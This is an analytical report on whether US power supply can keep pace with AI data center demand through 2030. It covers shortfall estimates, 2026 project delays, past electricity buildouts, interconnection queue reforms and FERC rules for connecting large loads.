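A rough subtraction puts the national shortfall in 2030 between zero and about 40 GW. Smith and colleagues' forecast implies 104 GW of new data center connections between 2024 and 2030. If the sites draw 50 to 70% of that at peak demand, they will need 52 to 73 GW of new supply. Epoch AI's tally of new gas and solar comes to about 106 GW by 2030, counting only what planners could rely on at peak demand.

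If data centers get a third of this supply, in line with their share of load growth under NERC's forecast, they will be 17 to 38 GW short. If they get half, the gap will be zero to 20 GW. Retiring old plants or building new ones in the wrong region would widen the gap. Flexible load could close it, since Epoch AI puts the theoretical potential at 76 GW.

Morgan Stanley's shortfall of about a third through 2028 falls within the same broad range in relative terms, but its analysts compare available power with the chip sales they expect. They wrote that the industry is making more chips "than there are places to put them". If companies expect this and order fewer chips, the measured shortfall will shrink even if the power supply doesn't grow. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens, according to Bryant, so it can adjust its orders late.

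PJM's capacity auctions provide market evidence, since companies must back their expectations with money. PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and prices rise when offers barely cover the demand that PJM forecasts. The annual cost of these payments had already risen more than sixfold in 2025, when PJM also fell short of its target.

Higher prices have brought in little new supply so far. Crosier and colleagues report that the July 2026 auction attracted about 525 MW of new resources for the year starting in mid-2028, while PJM's forecast of demand for that year rose by about 2,000 MW, mostly because of data centers.

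Part of this scarcity comes from demand that doesn't exist yet. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers that developers expected to open in 2027 and 2028. If many of those never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need. The auctions show that PJM has less supply than its forecast requires, but they can't show whether the forecast is right.

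Crosier and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak response to high prices. The first is that new gas turbines now take five to seven years to arrive. The second is that a company that already owns power plants may stop building while demand is still growing, because each new plant lowers the price its existing plants earn. If the second explanation is right, a faster connection queue would help less than the rules view suggests.

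The model by Crosier and colleagues also shows which customers might go without power. It starts with Texas at a price of $30 per megawatt-hour, with data centers using 8 GW and everyone else using 55 GW. Data centers keep buying some power until the price reaches $150, while other customers stop at $70. If nobody adds supply while data centers try to add 6 GW of demand a year, the price doubles within about ten years. On the model's demand curves, data centers would then draw about 40 GW and everyone else little more than 20 GW. The researchers chose the price limits for illustration, and a decade without new plants is very unlikely. But as long as AI companies can outbid other customers, a national shortage could be severe without slowing AI much.

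The outlook is more worrying in some regions. Goldman Sachs sees the greatest reliability risks in the Mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest, and thinks grids there may have to turn some data centers away. The head of Exelon, a large utility, has warned of possible rolling blackouts as soon as 2027 in the regions where power supply is tightest.

### How 2026 compares with the forecasts

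The claim that up to half of the data center capacity due in 2026 could be delayed began with the research firm Sightline Climate (2026), which tracked 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. At least 16 GW was due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Because large data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build, the firm concluded that 30–50% of the capacity was unlikely to open by the end of the year.

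Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) showed in February that the count was global. The count was also about delays, and Sightline Climate had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media.

On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline Climate's data to report that the United States had about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Within days, other outlets turned this into the headlines that Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) credited the finding to a firm called Currence but gave the same figures of 777 sites, 16 GW and 5 GW. These reports appear to repeat one count from early in the year, so they shouldn't be treated as separate estimates.

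That count was probably too low. Knuhtsen and colleagues report, from satellite images, that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Goldman Sachs, which also allows for delays, still expected 13.7 GW of new US capacity in 2026, compared with the 8.5 GW that developers added in 2025. Of that 13.7 GW, 2.2 GW had opened by the end of March. Developers announce far more capacity than anyone expects them to build, so widespread delays and record growth can happen in the same year.

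The Financial Times reported in October that at least 47 large US projects had run into trouble in 2026, citing RegLayer, a firm that tracks regulation. Christian says all 47 fell through. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same article, says they were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval. Delayed projects may still open, so the number lost could be much smaller than 47.

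Counts of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed are higher because they include smaller projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same group's second-quarter count as 45 projects worth $68 billion. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. Adding these figures could count the same project more than once. According to Bryant, one gigawatt of computing can cost tens of billions of dollars, so $130 billion might represent only a few gigawatts if it includes the chips.

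### Power and the other causes of delay

Only some of these delays are evidence of a power shortage. Goldman Sachs names supply chains and labor as the most common causes, although it says the availability of power largely determines where developers build. Top electricians now earn $750,000 a year, according to Bryant, and almost half of the planned US capacity belongs to companies that have never built a data center.

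A data center campus can fall behind schedule even when its power is arranged. The developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW at a New Jersey campus by the end of 2025. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took much longer than putting up the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only about 25 MW was running by mid-December.

When transformers are scarce, a shortage of equipment is hard to separate from a shortage of power. A data center without a transformer can't use electricity even where power is plentiful, so building more power plants wouldn't help. Several leading manufacturers of electrical equipment have full order books for the next three to four years, and one small transformer part now takes three to five years to arrive.

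Financing became a larger obstacle in the fall. According to Christian, people in the industry told the Financial Times that high interest rates and weak bond markets were threatening their plans. Nscale, a British company, has a contract worth about $45 billion to supply Anthropic with computing. 정 reports that Anthropic could cancel it if Nscale fails to finance its West Virginia data center or deliver on time. When a project fails for lack of money, its place in the queue and its share of the power become available to others, which slightly reduces the shortage.

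The evidence from 2026 favors the short-delay view for projects already under construction, but PJM's auctions and Morgan Stanley's estimate give the shortage view more support from 2028 onward. The next test is 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects developers to open 36 GW, almost three times as much as in 2026. If they open far less than that while finished buildings and chips sit without power, the shortage view will have been right.

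## How fast countries have expanded their electricity supply before

Past buildouts offer some evidence of whether the United States can build enough power for AI by 2030. In five well-known cases, a country or state expanded its electricity supply by at least 4% a year, faster than the 2–3% a year that Epoch AI thinks AI would require of the United States.

The US figures come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. The *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) covers the postwar decades and recent years, and the *Annual Energy Review 2011* gives more detail for the years around 2000. Both use net summer capacity, the most power that plants can send out in summer, which is slightly below nameplate capacity. The figures are year-end totals, so they fall when old plants retire.

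The figures for France, and for China in 2000, come from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) country tables. China's total for 2025 comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The Texas figures, from Works in Progress, are the highest output that solar farms and batteries reached, not their capacity.

| Case | Period | Start and end | Added per year | Growth per year | What made it possible |
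|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US utilities | 1950–1975 | 69 to 491 GW | 17 GW | 8.2% | Monopoly utilities with fast-growing demand |
| US gas boom | End of 1999 to end of 2004 | 786 to 963 GW | 35 GW | 4.1% | Independent developers and spare room on the grid |
| France | 1974–1990 | 45 to 104 GW | 3.7 GW | 5.4% | One state utility ordering standard reactors in bulk |
| China | 2000–2025 | 299 to 3,891 GW | 144 GW | 10.8% | State planning, industrial demand and large equipment factories |
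| Texas solar | December 2020 to September 2025 | 4 to 29.8 GW | 5.4 GW | 53% | Quick connections and market prices |
| Texas batteries | 2020 to October 2025 | Almost none to 8.6 GW | About 1.8 GW | No meaningful rate | The same, plus cheap midday solar power |

The Texas percentage isn't comparable with the others because it covers one technology that started from very little. Each year, solar and batteries together added capacity equal to about 8% of the Texas grid's record peak demand, which was 85.9 GW as of October 2025.

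These cases are also famous because they were fast. US capacity grew by only 0.9% a year from 2005 to 2020, when demand was flat.

### How each buildout worked

Between 1950 and 1975, US utilities held local monopolies and could expect their customers to pay for new plants. Households were buying air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines, and electricity use grew by 5% a year or more. Utilities added 31 GW of capacity a year in the first half of the 1970s, their fastest five years. Nearly all their capacity in 1975 was fossil, hydroelectric or nuclear, and most of it could run when demand peaked.

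Independent companies drove the gas boom, selling into wholesale markets that regulators had opened to them. Works in Progress notes that the grid had plenty of spare capacity at the time. US capacity grew by 10 GW in 1999, 26 GW in 2000, 37 GW in 2001 and 57 GW in 2002, so the industry took about three years to reach its peak rate. The boom ended almost as quickly, and gas capacity grew by only about 6 GW a year from 2004 to 2010.

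France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil embargo, when imported oil met 70% of its energy needs. The state utility, EDF, ordered 16 reactors in 1974. *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* attributes the program's speed to bulk orders of a standard design, sites that EDF had screened in advance, and safety rules that EDF and government experts settled almost in secret. The United States, by contrast, had dozens of utilities, each with its own builder and engineers, according to Invention & Technology, a history magazine.

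Even so, the four reactors that France began building in 1974 only reached the grid between March 1979 and August 1980. Eight more connected in 1981, adding 7.3 GW to a system of about 64 GW.

France also built more than it needed. From 1980 to 1990, annual nuclear output rose by 253 TWh while the country's electricity use rose by 104 TWh. Much of the difference replaced coal and oil. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, says EDF never canceled an order and left the country with lasting overcapacity.

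China's electricity supply was already expanding fast before the solar boom. Its generating capacity rose from 357 GW at the end of 2002 to 792 GW six years later, according to Industrial Info Resources' *China's Installed Generation Capacity Surpasses 800 Gigawatts* (2009). That is growth of about 14% a year. About two-thirds of the growth since 2000 has come after 2015, when China Energy Portal's *2015 detailed electricity statistics* put the total at 1,525 GW. The figure for 2000 is slightly uncertain. Energy News Bulletin's *China to triple electricity generation* gives 319 GW, which would lower the average annual growth rate since 2000 from 10.8% to 10.5%.

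China had power shortages even while it was building rapidly. In 2004, supply fell 30 GW short at peak times, and coastal provinces had severe power cuts, according to Xinhua's *China's power generating capacity tops 400m kw* (2004). The same report said the country would need another 500 GW over the next 15 years, but China added more than 450 GW in less than six. Officials had badly underestimated both how much power the economy would need and how quickly the industry could build.

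Texas lets a new power plant connect before the grid upgrades around it are finished, provided the plant cuts its output when the lines are full. Works in Progress considers this rule a large part of why projects there connect sooner. The state is still speeding up, and developers plan to add about 17 GW of solar and 13 GW of batteries there in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That single year would nearly match the combined total of the two Texas rows in the table.

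### The growth AI would need

Epoch AI treats AI's 100 GW as around 10% of the country's peak capacity, which implies a base of about 1,000 GW. Growing from 1,000 to 1,100 GW requires growth of 1.9% a year over five years, or 2.4% a year over four.

The result depends on the base. US peak demand was 745 GW in 2024, and 100 GW is 13% of that. The table repeats the calculation for both bases and for the higher estimate of 250 GW, which Epoch AI doubts but doesn't rule out.

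| Base | 100 GW in 5 years | 100 GW in 4 years | 250 GW in 5 years | 250 GW in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GW of capacity | 1.9% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| 745 GW of peak demand | 2.6% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.5% |

The 100 GW case is slower than any national buildout in the first table. The 250 GW case is faster than the gas boom but slower than the growth from 1950 to 1975.

The comparison is less favorable in gigawatts than in percentages. The 100 GW case requires 20 to 25 GW of firm supply a year. The gas boom added 35 GW a year, or about 28 GW of firm supply if planners count on 80% of a gas plant's capacity, as Epoch AI says they might. The 250 GW case requires 50 GW or more a year, which the United States has never sustained. Percentages are a reasonable guide to what the economy can afford, since a richer country can pay for more plants, but gigawatts are a better guide to how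 many turbines, transformers and electricians the work requires.

Epoch AI's calculation also treats all 100 GW as new demand. The AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 could already draw up to about 22 GW, and subtracting that lowers the five-year growth rate on the 1,000 GW base from 1.9% to 1.5%. But the calculation leaves out growth in other customers' demand, which could matter more. NERC's forecast implies that these customers will draw about 106 GW more on average in 2030 than in 2024. If NERC is right, the country will need roughly 200 GW of new supply even if AI stays at 100 GW, which is most of the way to the higher case. The IEA expects much slower growth.

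### China and the United States in 2025

China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. AFP (2026), using data from China's National Energy Administration, reported that China added 543 GW. China's statistics bureau put total capacity at 3,891 GW, up 16.1% in a year, an increase of about 540 GW. The industry's annual report, reproduced in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), rounds the increase to 550 GW. EIA counts 53 GW of new US capacity, the most since 2002, or 50 GW after retirements.

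The US and Chinese figures don't cover quite the same things. EIA's US figure includes 15 GW of batteries, while the Chinese industry report lists storage separately. Without batteries, the ratio is about 14 to 1. But the US figure also leaves out small-scale solar, which the Chinese figure includes.

Most of China's new capacity was also solar (315 GW) and wind (119 GW), so output rose far less than capacity. The country generated 488 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, or 56 GW averaged over the year.

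Even with solar and wind discounted, China still added far more capacity than the US, because it also built about 93 GW of coal and gas plants. By PJM's ratings, which are only a rough guide outside its region, China's new solar, wind, coal and gas plants could be counted on for about 160 GW at peak demand. US additions in 2025, after retirements and before counting batteries, could be counted on for about 6 GW, because total fossil and nuclear capacity rose by less than 1 GW.

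US capacity grew by 4.1% in 2025, faster than AI would require, but firm supply grew far more slowly. Even if planners counted every new battery in full, the year's firm additions would be about 22 GW, roughly what AI alone would need each year in the 100 GW case. Planners are unlikely to count batteries in full, since a battery can run for only a few hours before it needs recharging.

The gap narrowed in early 2026. Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026) put the Chinese total at 4,010 GW at the end of May, an increase of about 24 GW a month. US capacity rose by about 4.6 GW a month through April. A few months of data are weak evidence of a trend, because developers finish many projects at the end of the year; the United States added 10 GW in December 2025 alone.

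China's numbers are poor evidence of what the United States could do by 2030. Industry and construction use 64% of China's electricity, so its utilities have had large new customers for decades. Chinese factories made 371 GW of power generation equipment in 2025, seven times what the United States installed. But the comparison does show that a large grid can physically grow faster than 2 or 3% a year.

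### How far the old cases apply

Monopolies or state planners ran three of the five buildouts, but the US power industry is now mostly competitive. A planner can order plants years ahead and charge customers for any mistakes, as France did, while an independent developer that builds too early loses its own money. Even so, the gas boom added more gigawatts a year than the monopoly utilities did in their best years, and Texas built its solar farms and batteries in a competitive market. Power supply can grow quickly in such a market once investors expect to profit. The weak response to high prices in PJM's auctions suggests that many investors don't yet expect a profit, or can't get the equipment.

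The gas boom differs most from the present in its equipment supply. In 2002, the United States added 57 GW in one year, nearly all of it gas. According to Epoch AI, GE Vernova expects to make 20 GW of gas turbines a year by 2026 and Siemens 22 GW, for customers worldwide. By 2028, GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW a year and Siemens more than 30 GW. Together with Mitsubishi Heavy, these companies have about 85% of the market. US customers account for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If the same shares applied to turbines, the United States would get about 16 GW from the two companies in 2028.

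Epoch AI's tally of supply includes over 100 GW of new US gas capacity by 2030. Developers plan to add only 6.3 GW to the grid in 2026, which would leave more than 23 GW a year for the following four years. Some turbines will go to data centers that don't use the grid, and EIA's data on planned additions may not include these. Even so, US buyers would probably have to outbid foreign ones or persuade turbine manufacturers to expand further. France's experience suggests that manufacturers will expand if they are confident the orders will come. Chalmers says that the long-term order book let the reactor builder Framatome invest in a specialized factory for heavy components, which opened in 1975.

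A common objection is that most of the old buildouts came before modern environmental law. This is a good reason to discount the US record of the 1950s and 1960s, and perhaps France's too. Until 1979, EDF didn't have to study the environmental effects of building at a particular site. Its Penly-2 reactor, begun in 1984, took about seven and a half years to reach the grid, compared with less than six years for reactors begun in 1974. But Penly-2 was also a larger design, and by then France had less need to hurry.

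The gas boom is evidence against much of the objection, because developers added 177 GW under the NEPA, Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act rules that date from around 1970. Many gas plants on private land need no NEPA review. Long transmission lines are more likely to need one, but the boom required few new lines because the grid had spare capacity. Environmental law therefore gives more reason to doubt that developers can deliver the power than that they can build the plants.

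Delivery matters more for AI than it did in past expansions because the new demand is concentrated in a few states. Postwar demand grew in almost every town, so a new plant nearly anywhere had customers nearby. *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal* (Majkut, 2025) cites industry data showing that nine states will have 70% of US data centers in 2030. Suppose those states have 40% of the country's peak demand, or about 300 GW, and have to supply 70 GW of the 100 GW that AI needs. Their supply would then have to grow by more than 4% a year, compared with 2.6% for the country as a whole.

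A country's record of adding electricity supply is almost no guide to how quickly a single site can get power. Texas added about 34 GW of solar and battery output in under five years, yet its grid operator could supply only eight of the buildings planned at OpenAI's Abilene campus until new lines were ready. The closest historical parallel to a gigawatt campus is a power station, which also needs heavy transmission lines at one point on the grid. EDF, which was in charge of both the reactors and the grid, took more than six years, from February 1975 to June 1981, to build four reactors with a combined 3.6 GW at Gravelines on the French coast. Data center developers want connections of similar size in two or three years.

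For the country as a whole, the record supports the short-delay view if AI needs about 100 GW and other demand grows slowly, and the shortage view if AI needs 250 GW or other demand grows as fast as NERC forecasts. EIA's counts of new capacity for 2027 and 2028 should show which view is closer. If gas plants and batteries don't start adding well over 20 GW of firm supply a year, the United States won't repeat the gas boom in time for 2030.

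## Why new power plants wait years to connect to the grid

Developers have proposed far more power plants than AI would need by 2030. At the end of 2025, they were waiting to connect 2,061 GW of generation and storage, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's July 2026 queue report. That is well above the roughly 1,300 GW of plants the country already has. Most of the proposed plants will never open, and those that do typically open about five years after their first application.

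### From application to agreement

A developer starts by asking the grid operator for a connection at a particular point. As with a data center, a system impact study then shows which parts of the grid would need upgrades and gives a first estimate of their cost. Outside Texas, developers usually have to pay that cost up front, so many withdraw when they see the estimate. Works in Progress reports that almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.

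If the developer continues, a facilities study produces a second cost estimate. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, the contract that allows the plant to connect. After that, the transmission owner starts building the upgrades. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to signature was 34 months.

The process for connecting new plants dates from 2003, when the power system had fewer and larger plants (Seel 2025, *Queued Up*). Under the original rules, applying cost little, and earlier applicants stayed ahead of later ones in the queue. Developers could learn the cost of connecting at a site only by applying there. It therefore made sense to apply early at several sites and keep the one that was cheapest to connect. Every extra application lengthened the wait, which gave developers more reason to apply before they had a customer or financing. Developers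 have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000.

### How one withdrawal affects other projects

Engineers study each plant on the assumption that the plants ahead of it in the queue will open and pay for their upgrades. Suppose plant A needs a $60 million line, and plant B, which applied later, can use the same line at no extra cost. If A withdraws, it won't pay for the line, so the engineers have to study B again, and B may owe the $60 million. If B can't afford it, the cost may pass to the next plant.

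This can happen very late. In a case that Works in Progress calls extreme, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million, or from about $138 to $409 per kilowatt, after the project was operating. For comparison, *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026) cites average costs of $73 per kilowatt for completed projects and $373 for withdrawn ones. A developer who had seen the second bill before construction might well have withdrawn the project, which could have forced further restudies.

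Heidari tested whether withdrawals spread from project to project, using about 14,000 dated withdrawals from seven grid regions. Heidari first divided the variance of the monthly withdrawal count by its average. The result would be about 1 if developers withdrew independently and at a steady rate, but it ranged from 5 in New York to 102 in California. Much of the California figure comes from one deadline in December 2024, and without that month it falls to 14.

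A second test looked at projects of the same type that entered the same region's queue within six months of each other. In four of the seven regions, these projects were more likely to withdraw within a year of one another than chance would predict, but by no more than 1.8 percentage points. Withdrawals clearly cluster in time, but the data can't show how much of this happens because one project's exit raises another's costs, since projects also face the same deadlines and policy changes.

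Heidari also simulated 500 projects that shared upgrade costs with an average of ten neighbors. Each project that left added 8% of its own cost to each neighbor's, and a project withdrew once its costs passed a limit. After Heidari removed 10% of the projects at random, about 15% ended up leaving. With 20 neighbors each, nearly all of them left. But with 20 neighbors, a departing project adds 160% of its own cost to the others, so the model creates new costs. When Heidari divided the 8% among the neighbors instead, the mass withdrawal no longer occurred. Neither rule comes from real cost data, so the simulation is better evidence that cost-sharing rules matter than of how many withdrawals a real departure would trigger.

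### How long plants wait

The figures below come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year plants began operating | Median wait from application | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Under 20 months | Works in Progress |
| 2023 | 55 months | Works in Progress |
| 2024–2025 | 62 months | Berkeley Lab, in Heidari |
| First half of 2026 | 58 months | Interconnection.fyi |

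*Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the queue-data company Interconnection.fyi, gives the newest figure, 58 months, down from the company's figure of 66 months for 2025. This drop is weak evidence about the effect of recent reforms, because a typical plant that opened in early 2026 had applied in 2021.

Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and 75% had withdrawn. Gas did somewhat better, at 17%, and battery storage worse, at 8%. These rates understate how many serious projects succeed, since a developer who applied at four sites and built at one adds three failures to the count. But Heidari calculates that developers had also withdrawn 41% of the capacity with connection agreements signed between 2000 and 2022.

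The interconnection queue has shrunk from its peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Interconnection.fyi counted 1,919 GW in June 2026, while S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW. But proposed gas capacity grew 23% in six months to 305 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi.

### Cluster studies and deposits

FERC's main reform, Order 2023, requires grid operators to study plants in groups called clusters and to favor projects that are ready to build. The plants in a cluster share the cost of upgrades, so one withdrawal does less damage to the rest. Developers must put down larger deposits, show that they control their sites and pay penalties if they withdraw late. Grid operators also face penalties if they miss study deadlines. A federal appeals court upheld the order in July 2026 (Simpser, Bell and Bagshaw, 2026, in *Energy Law*).

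Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026), in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, found no strong evidence yet that connections had become faster. They wrote for a trade group whose members want faster connections for clean energy, but their account of cluster studies is hard to dismiss. All but one of the regional grid operators under FERC had adopted cluster studies before FERC's order took effect, and some still had severe delays. MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, planned to finish studying each cluster in about a year, but has been taking three or four. Its 2022 cluster contained 778 requests, with more total capacity than the region's peak demand.

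Deposits and penalties seem to have done more to discourage weak projects. About half of the requests in MISO's 2023 cluster left before the first full study, which MISO attributes to a new withdrawal penalty. Nationally, the median project that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months in 2024. Part of that drop may reflect which clusters happened to reach a decision deadline.

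The record 2025 withdrawals, more than 750 GW, also had several causes, including changes in tax law and deadlines in large clusters, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026). Campbell and colleagues doubt that the right projects always leave, because a developer with a good site may withdraw if it is less willing to risk a penalty.

Some regions now limit how much proposed generating capacity they study. After receiving 347 GW of connection requests in 2023, California ranked projects by readiness and by demand from local utilities, and capped the amount it would study in each zone at 150% of the grid capacity available there. By 2026 its queue had fallen to 182 GW, half its 2023 size, according to S&P Global.

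PJM stopped reviewing new connection requests for more than four years while it worked through its backlog, which fell from about 200 GW in 2023 to 30 GW in February 2026. By the time the first new application window closed in April, developers had applied to connect another 220 GW, including 106 GW of gas. If PJM issues agreements within one to two years, as it expects, gas plants in this group could have theirs between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Construction takes another one to three years, so many of these plants will be finished too late to supply the data centers due in 2028.

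### Faster studies and fast lanes

Software has sped up parts of the interconnection studies. SPP, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, has cut the time it takes to build a study's computer model from 12 weeks to two. MISO finished the first phase of its 2023 cluster in about 90 days, compared with more than two years for earlier ones. But developers complain that they can't reproduce the results and don't trust the cost estimates, which they must use to decide whether to risk a penalty. MISO also postponed its later study phases every month in the first half of 2026. Software can shorten a restudy, but it can't prevent projects from withdrawing or add capacity to a full line.

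PJM, MISO and SPP have also created fast lanes for plants they want sooner. PJM favored projects that were ready to build and could supply power when demand peaks. MISO requires a state regulator or similar body to confirm a local need, and SPP let utilities nominate projects. All three mainly chose gas plants.

| Fast lane | Capacity chosen | Gas or other thermal plants |
|---|---|---|
| PJM, 2025 | 51 projects, 11.8 GW | 7.75 GW (66%) |
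| MISO, first two rounds | 25 projects, 12.1 GW | 9.1 GW (75%) |
| SPP, 2025 | 36 projects, 13.3 GW | 9.6 GW (72%) |

Gas made up only about 12% of the national queue at the end of 2025. Its share of the fast lanes is much larger, partly because all three programs aim to meet peak demand, and planners give solar and wind little credit for meeting it. Projects selected through the three programs total about 37 GW, of which 26 GW is gas or other thermal capacity. That would cover little more than one year of the firm supply AI would need in the 100 GW case, and some of the projects won't come online.

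In PJM, developers had withdrawn 28% of the fast-lane capacity by early 2026, a rate similar to the ordinary queue's. One project's grid upgrades came to $1.3 billion in the first studies. PJM has since cut the total upgrade cost for the cluster that includes the fast-lane projects from $15.5 billion to $5.2 billion, largely by counting lines already in its regional plan. Planning lines beforehand therefore helped more than studying projects quickly.

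Heidari warns that fast lanes take engineers away from the standard queue, so other projects wait longer and more of them drop out, but the simulation didn't test this. According to the consulting firm Grid Strategies, opponents of MISO's program object that it shifts risk to other developers. MISO studies its fast-lane and standard projects in separate models, so both groups can end up claiming the same spare capacity. MISO replies that the fast-lane projects won't directly affect the other studies or their costs. Its standard clusters have fallen further behind schedule, but they were already years late before the fast lane opened.

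### Charging for a place

Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in the fast lane for grid connection. Developers know things that a scoring system misses, such as whether the neighbors are likely to object, and would bid less for a site that might fail. Auctions would also let AI companies use their willingness to pay for electricity to get faster connections, at least for the plants that supply them.

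But the winner of an auction would only be buying a faster study. PJM's fast-lane projects got faster studies and still faced large bills for power lines. An auction would probably work best where the grid already has spare capacity or a planned line will soon add some.

SPP is trying a fixed price instead. Its planners choose locations with existing or planned capacity, and a developer pays a known fee per megawatt to connect there. SPP expects to sign agreements 180 days after applications close, compared with at least a year under its old process. By late 2025, it had identified 680 possible locations with room for 250 GW. SPP planned to announce the fee by the end of 2026. If it is too high, only the largest developers will be able to pay, and if it is too low, speculative requests will return.

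### Why Texas is faster

Texas lets new power plants start operating before wider grid upgrades are finished, under a rule called "connect and manage." A transmission company builds the local connection, and the grid operator orders plants to produce less when lines are full. *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?* (Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues, 2026) found that Texas plants took a median of 47 months to start operating, compared with 72 months for plants with comparable connection service elsewhere. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management* reports that Texas added about 43 GW this way from 2020 to 2024, while PJM, a grid twice as large, added 18 GW.

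In return, a Texas plant gives up any guarantee that it can sell its full output. If too many solar farms connect behind the same line, they all lose sales on sunny afternoons. Campbell and colleagues say that developers in Texas withdraw projects more from fear of congested lines than because of upgrade costs. Since January 2026, developers have also had to pay connection costs above an allowance of $14 million or $20 million, depending on the voltage.

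Other regions have offered a similar service, called energy-only, since 2003. It lets a plant sell power when the lines have room but usually excludes it from payments for being available at peak demand. This should be cheaper and faster than firm service, but Norris and colleagues found almost no difference in the time to operation, with medians of 72 and 74 months. The main reason is that grid operators still study energy-only plants in ways that require upgrades. In the mid-2000s, about 80% of these plants owed nothing for network upgrades, but by 2022 only about 10% did. Developers responded by choosing energy-only service for 9% of requests in 2020–2023, down from 45% in 2000–2004.

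Copying Texas would therefore mean changing how engineers study a plant, and perhaps how the market pays it. A Senate bill would require a faster service of this kind. The service might not save the full 25 months, because Texas also has lighter siting and permitting rules. The 25-month figure is also uncertain because few energy-only plants elsewhere had complete dates to compare. A faster connection also doesn't ensure that electricity can reach a data center when demand peaks and lines are most likely to be full.

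### Lines and transformers

Plants with connection agreements still have to wait for equipment and construction. At the end of 2025, 536 GW of the capacity in US queues had a draft or signed agreement. In PJM, developers had signed agreements for 54 GW by February 2026, but many of those projects had problems with permits, sites or supplies.

The causes of delay vary by region. MISO attributed 40% of its delays to transmission owners, 18% to regulation and 8% to supply chains. In PJM, permitting accounted for 29% of the changes to construction schedules, supply chains for 23% and transmission owners for 11%. Campbell and colleagues complain that regions don't report delays in a standard way, so part of the difference may come from how each region classifies its delays.

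A new transmission line can take longer than the studies, up to five years at American Transmission Company. Large transformers are also slow to arrive. MISO and SPP have planned five major lines along their shared border that should make room for 28.6 GW of new plants. They expect the lines to enter service between 2031 and 2034.

Some plants can avoid this wait. A new plant can take over the connection of one that is retiring, or share a connection that an existing plant rarely uses in full. California also uses automatic controls that cut a plant's output when a line fails, which lets engineers load lines more heavily when the grid is running normally. The state's grid operator says these controls have made room for about 21 GW.

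The evidence suggests that plants have waited so long mainly because of the rules for connecting to the grid, but a limited supply of transmission lines and equipment restricts how much capacity new rules can add before 2030. The clearest test will be whether the grid operator PJM issues connection agreements to its April 2026 applicants by mid-2028, and how many of the plants that already have agreements open by then.

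## Whether new rules will connect data centers to the grid sooner

Data centers, unlike power plants, have no standard federal process for connecting to the grid. Each utility has its own application and timetable, and PJM has no queue for large loads, relying on utilities to report the ones they expect (PJM, 2026). Over the past year, FERC and the grid operators have been writing rules to fill this gap, but many haven't taken effect.

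### Who has authority over the connection

The gap comes partly from the division of authority between FERC and the states. This division caused few problems when hardly any retail customers were large enough to affect the regional grid, but data centers often are. The utility AES Ohio forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand.

In June 2026, FERC claimed exclusive authority over the rules for studying large loads in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), because these studies determine which upgrades a load needs and the cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates. FERC leaves the states to decide the terms of retail sales, who may sell to retail customers, and where a data center can be built. It has not settled whether it has authority over other parts of the connection process.

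Under FERC's rules, the transmission customer is usually the utility that serves the data center. FERC can set rules for how the utility requests service, but it has much less power over the data center.

In October 2025, the Energy Department told FERC to consider standard procedures and contracts for connecting large loads across the country. State regulators objected, according to the law firm White & Case, and FERC eventually took a narrower approach, ordering the six grid operators it regulates to justify or change their own rules. The orders don't cover most of the Southeast or much of the West, where utilities run the grid without a regional operator.

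### Data centers that share a site with a power plant

FERC acted first on data centers that connect on a power plant's side of the grid connection. These sites can take much of their electricity directly from the plant, but they may still need the grid when the plant is down. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* (December 2025) required PJM to offer them a choice of three transmission services.

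The first is ordinary firm service for the site's full demand. The second is firm service up to a limit the customer chooses. For example, a 1 GW campus beside an 800 MW plant might reserve 200 MW. If the plant failed, the campus would have to cut its use to 200 MW or run its own generators. The third is non-firm service, which PJM provides only when the grid has room. Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers* explains that customers who choose ordinary firm service can also use non-firm service while they wait for grid upgrades.

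FERC also limited a practice that had let these sites avoid transmission charges. When calculating what they owed, PJM's utilities had been able to subtract any amount of load served by an on-site generator. The new limit is 50 MW, according to National Law Review.

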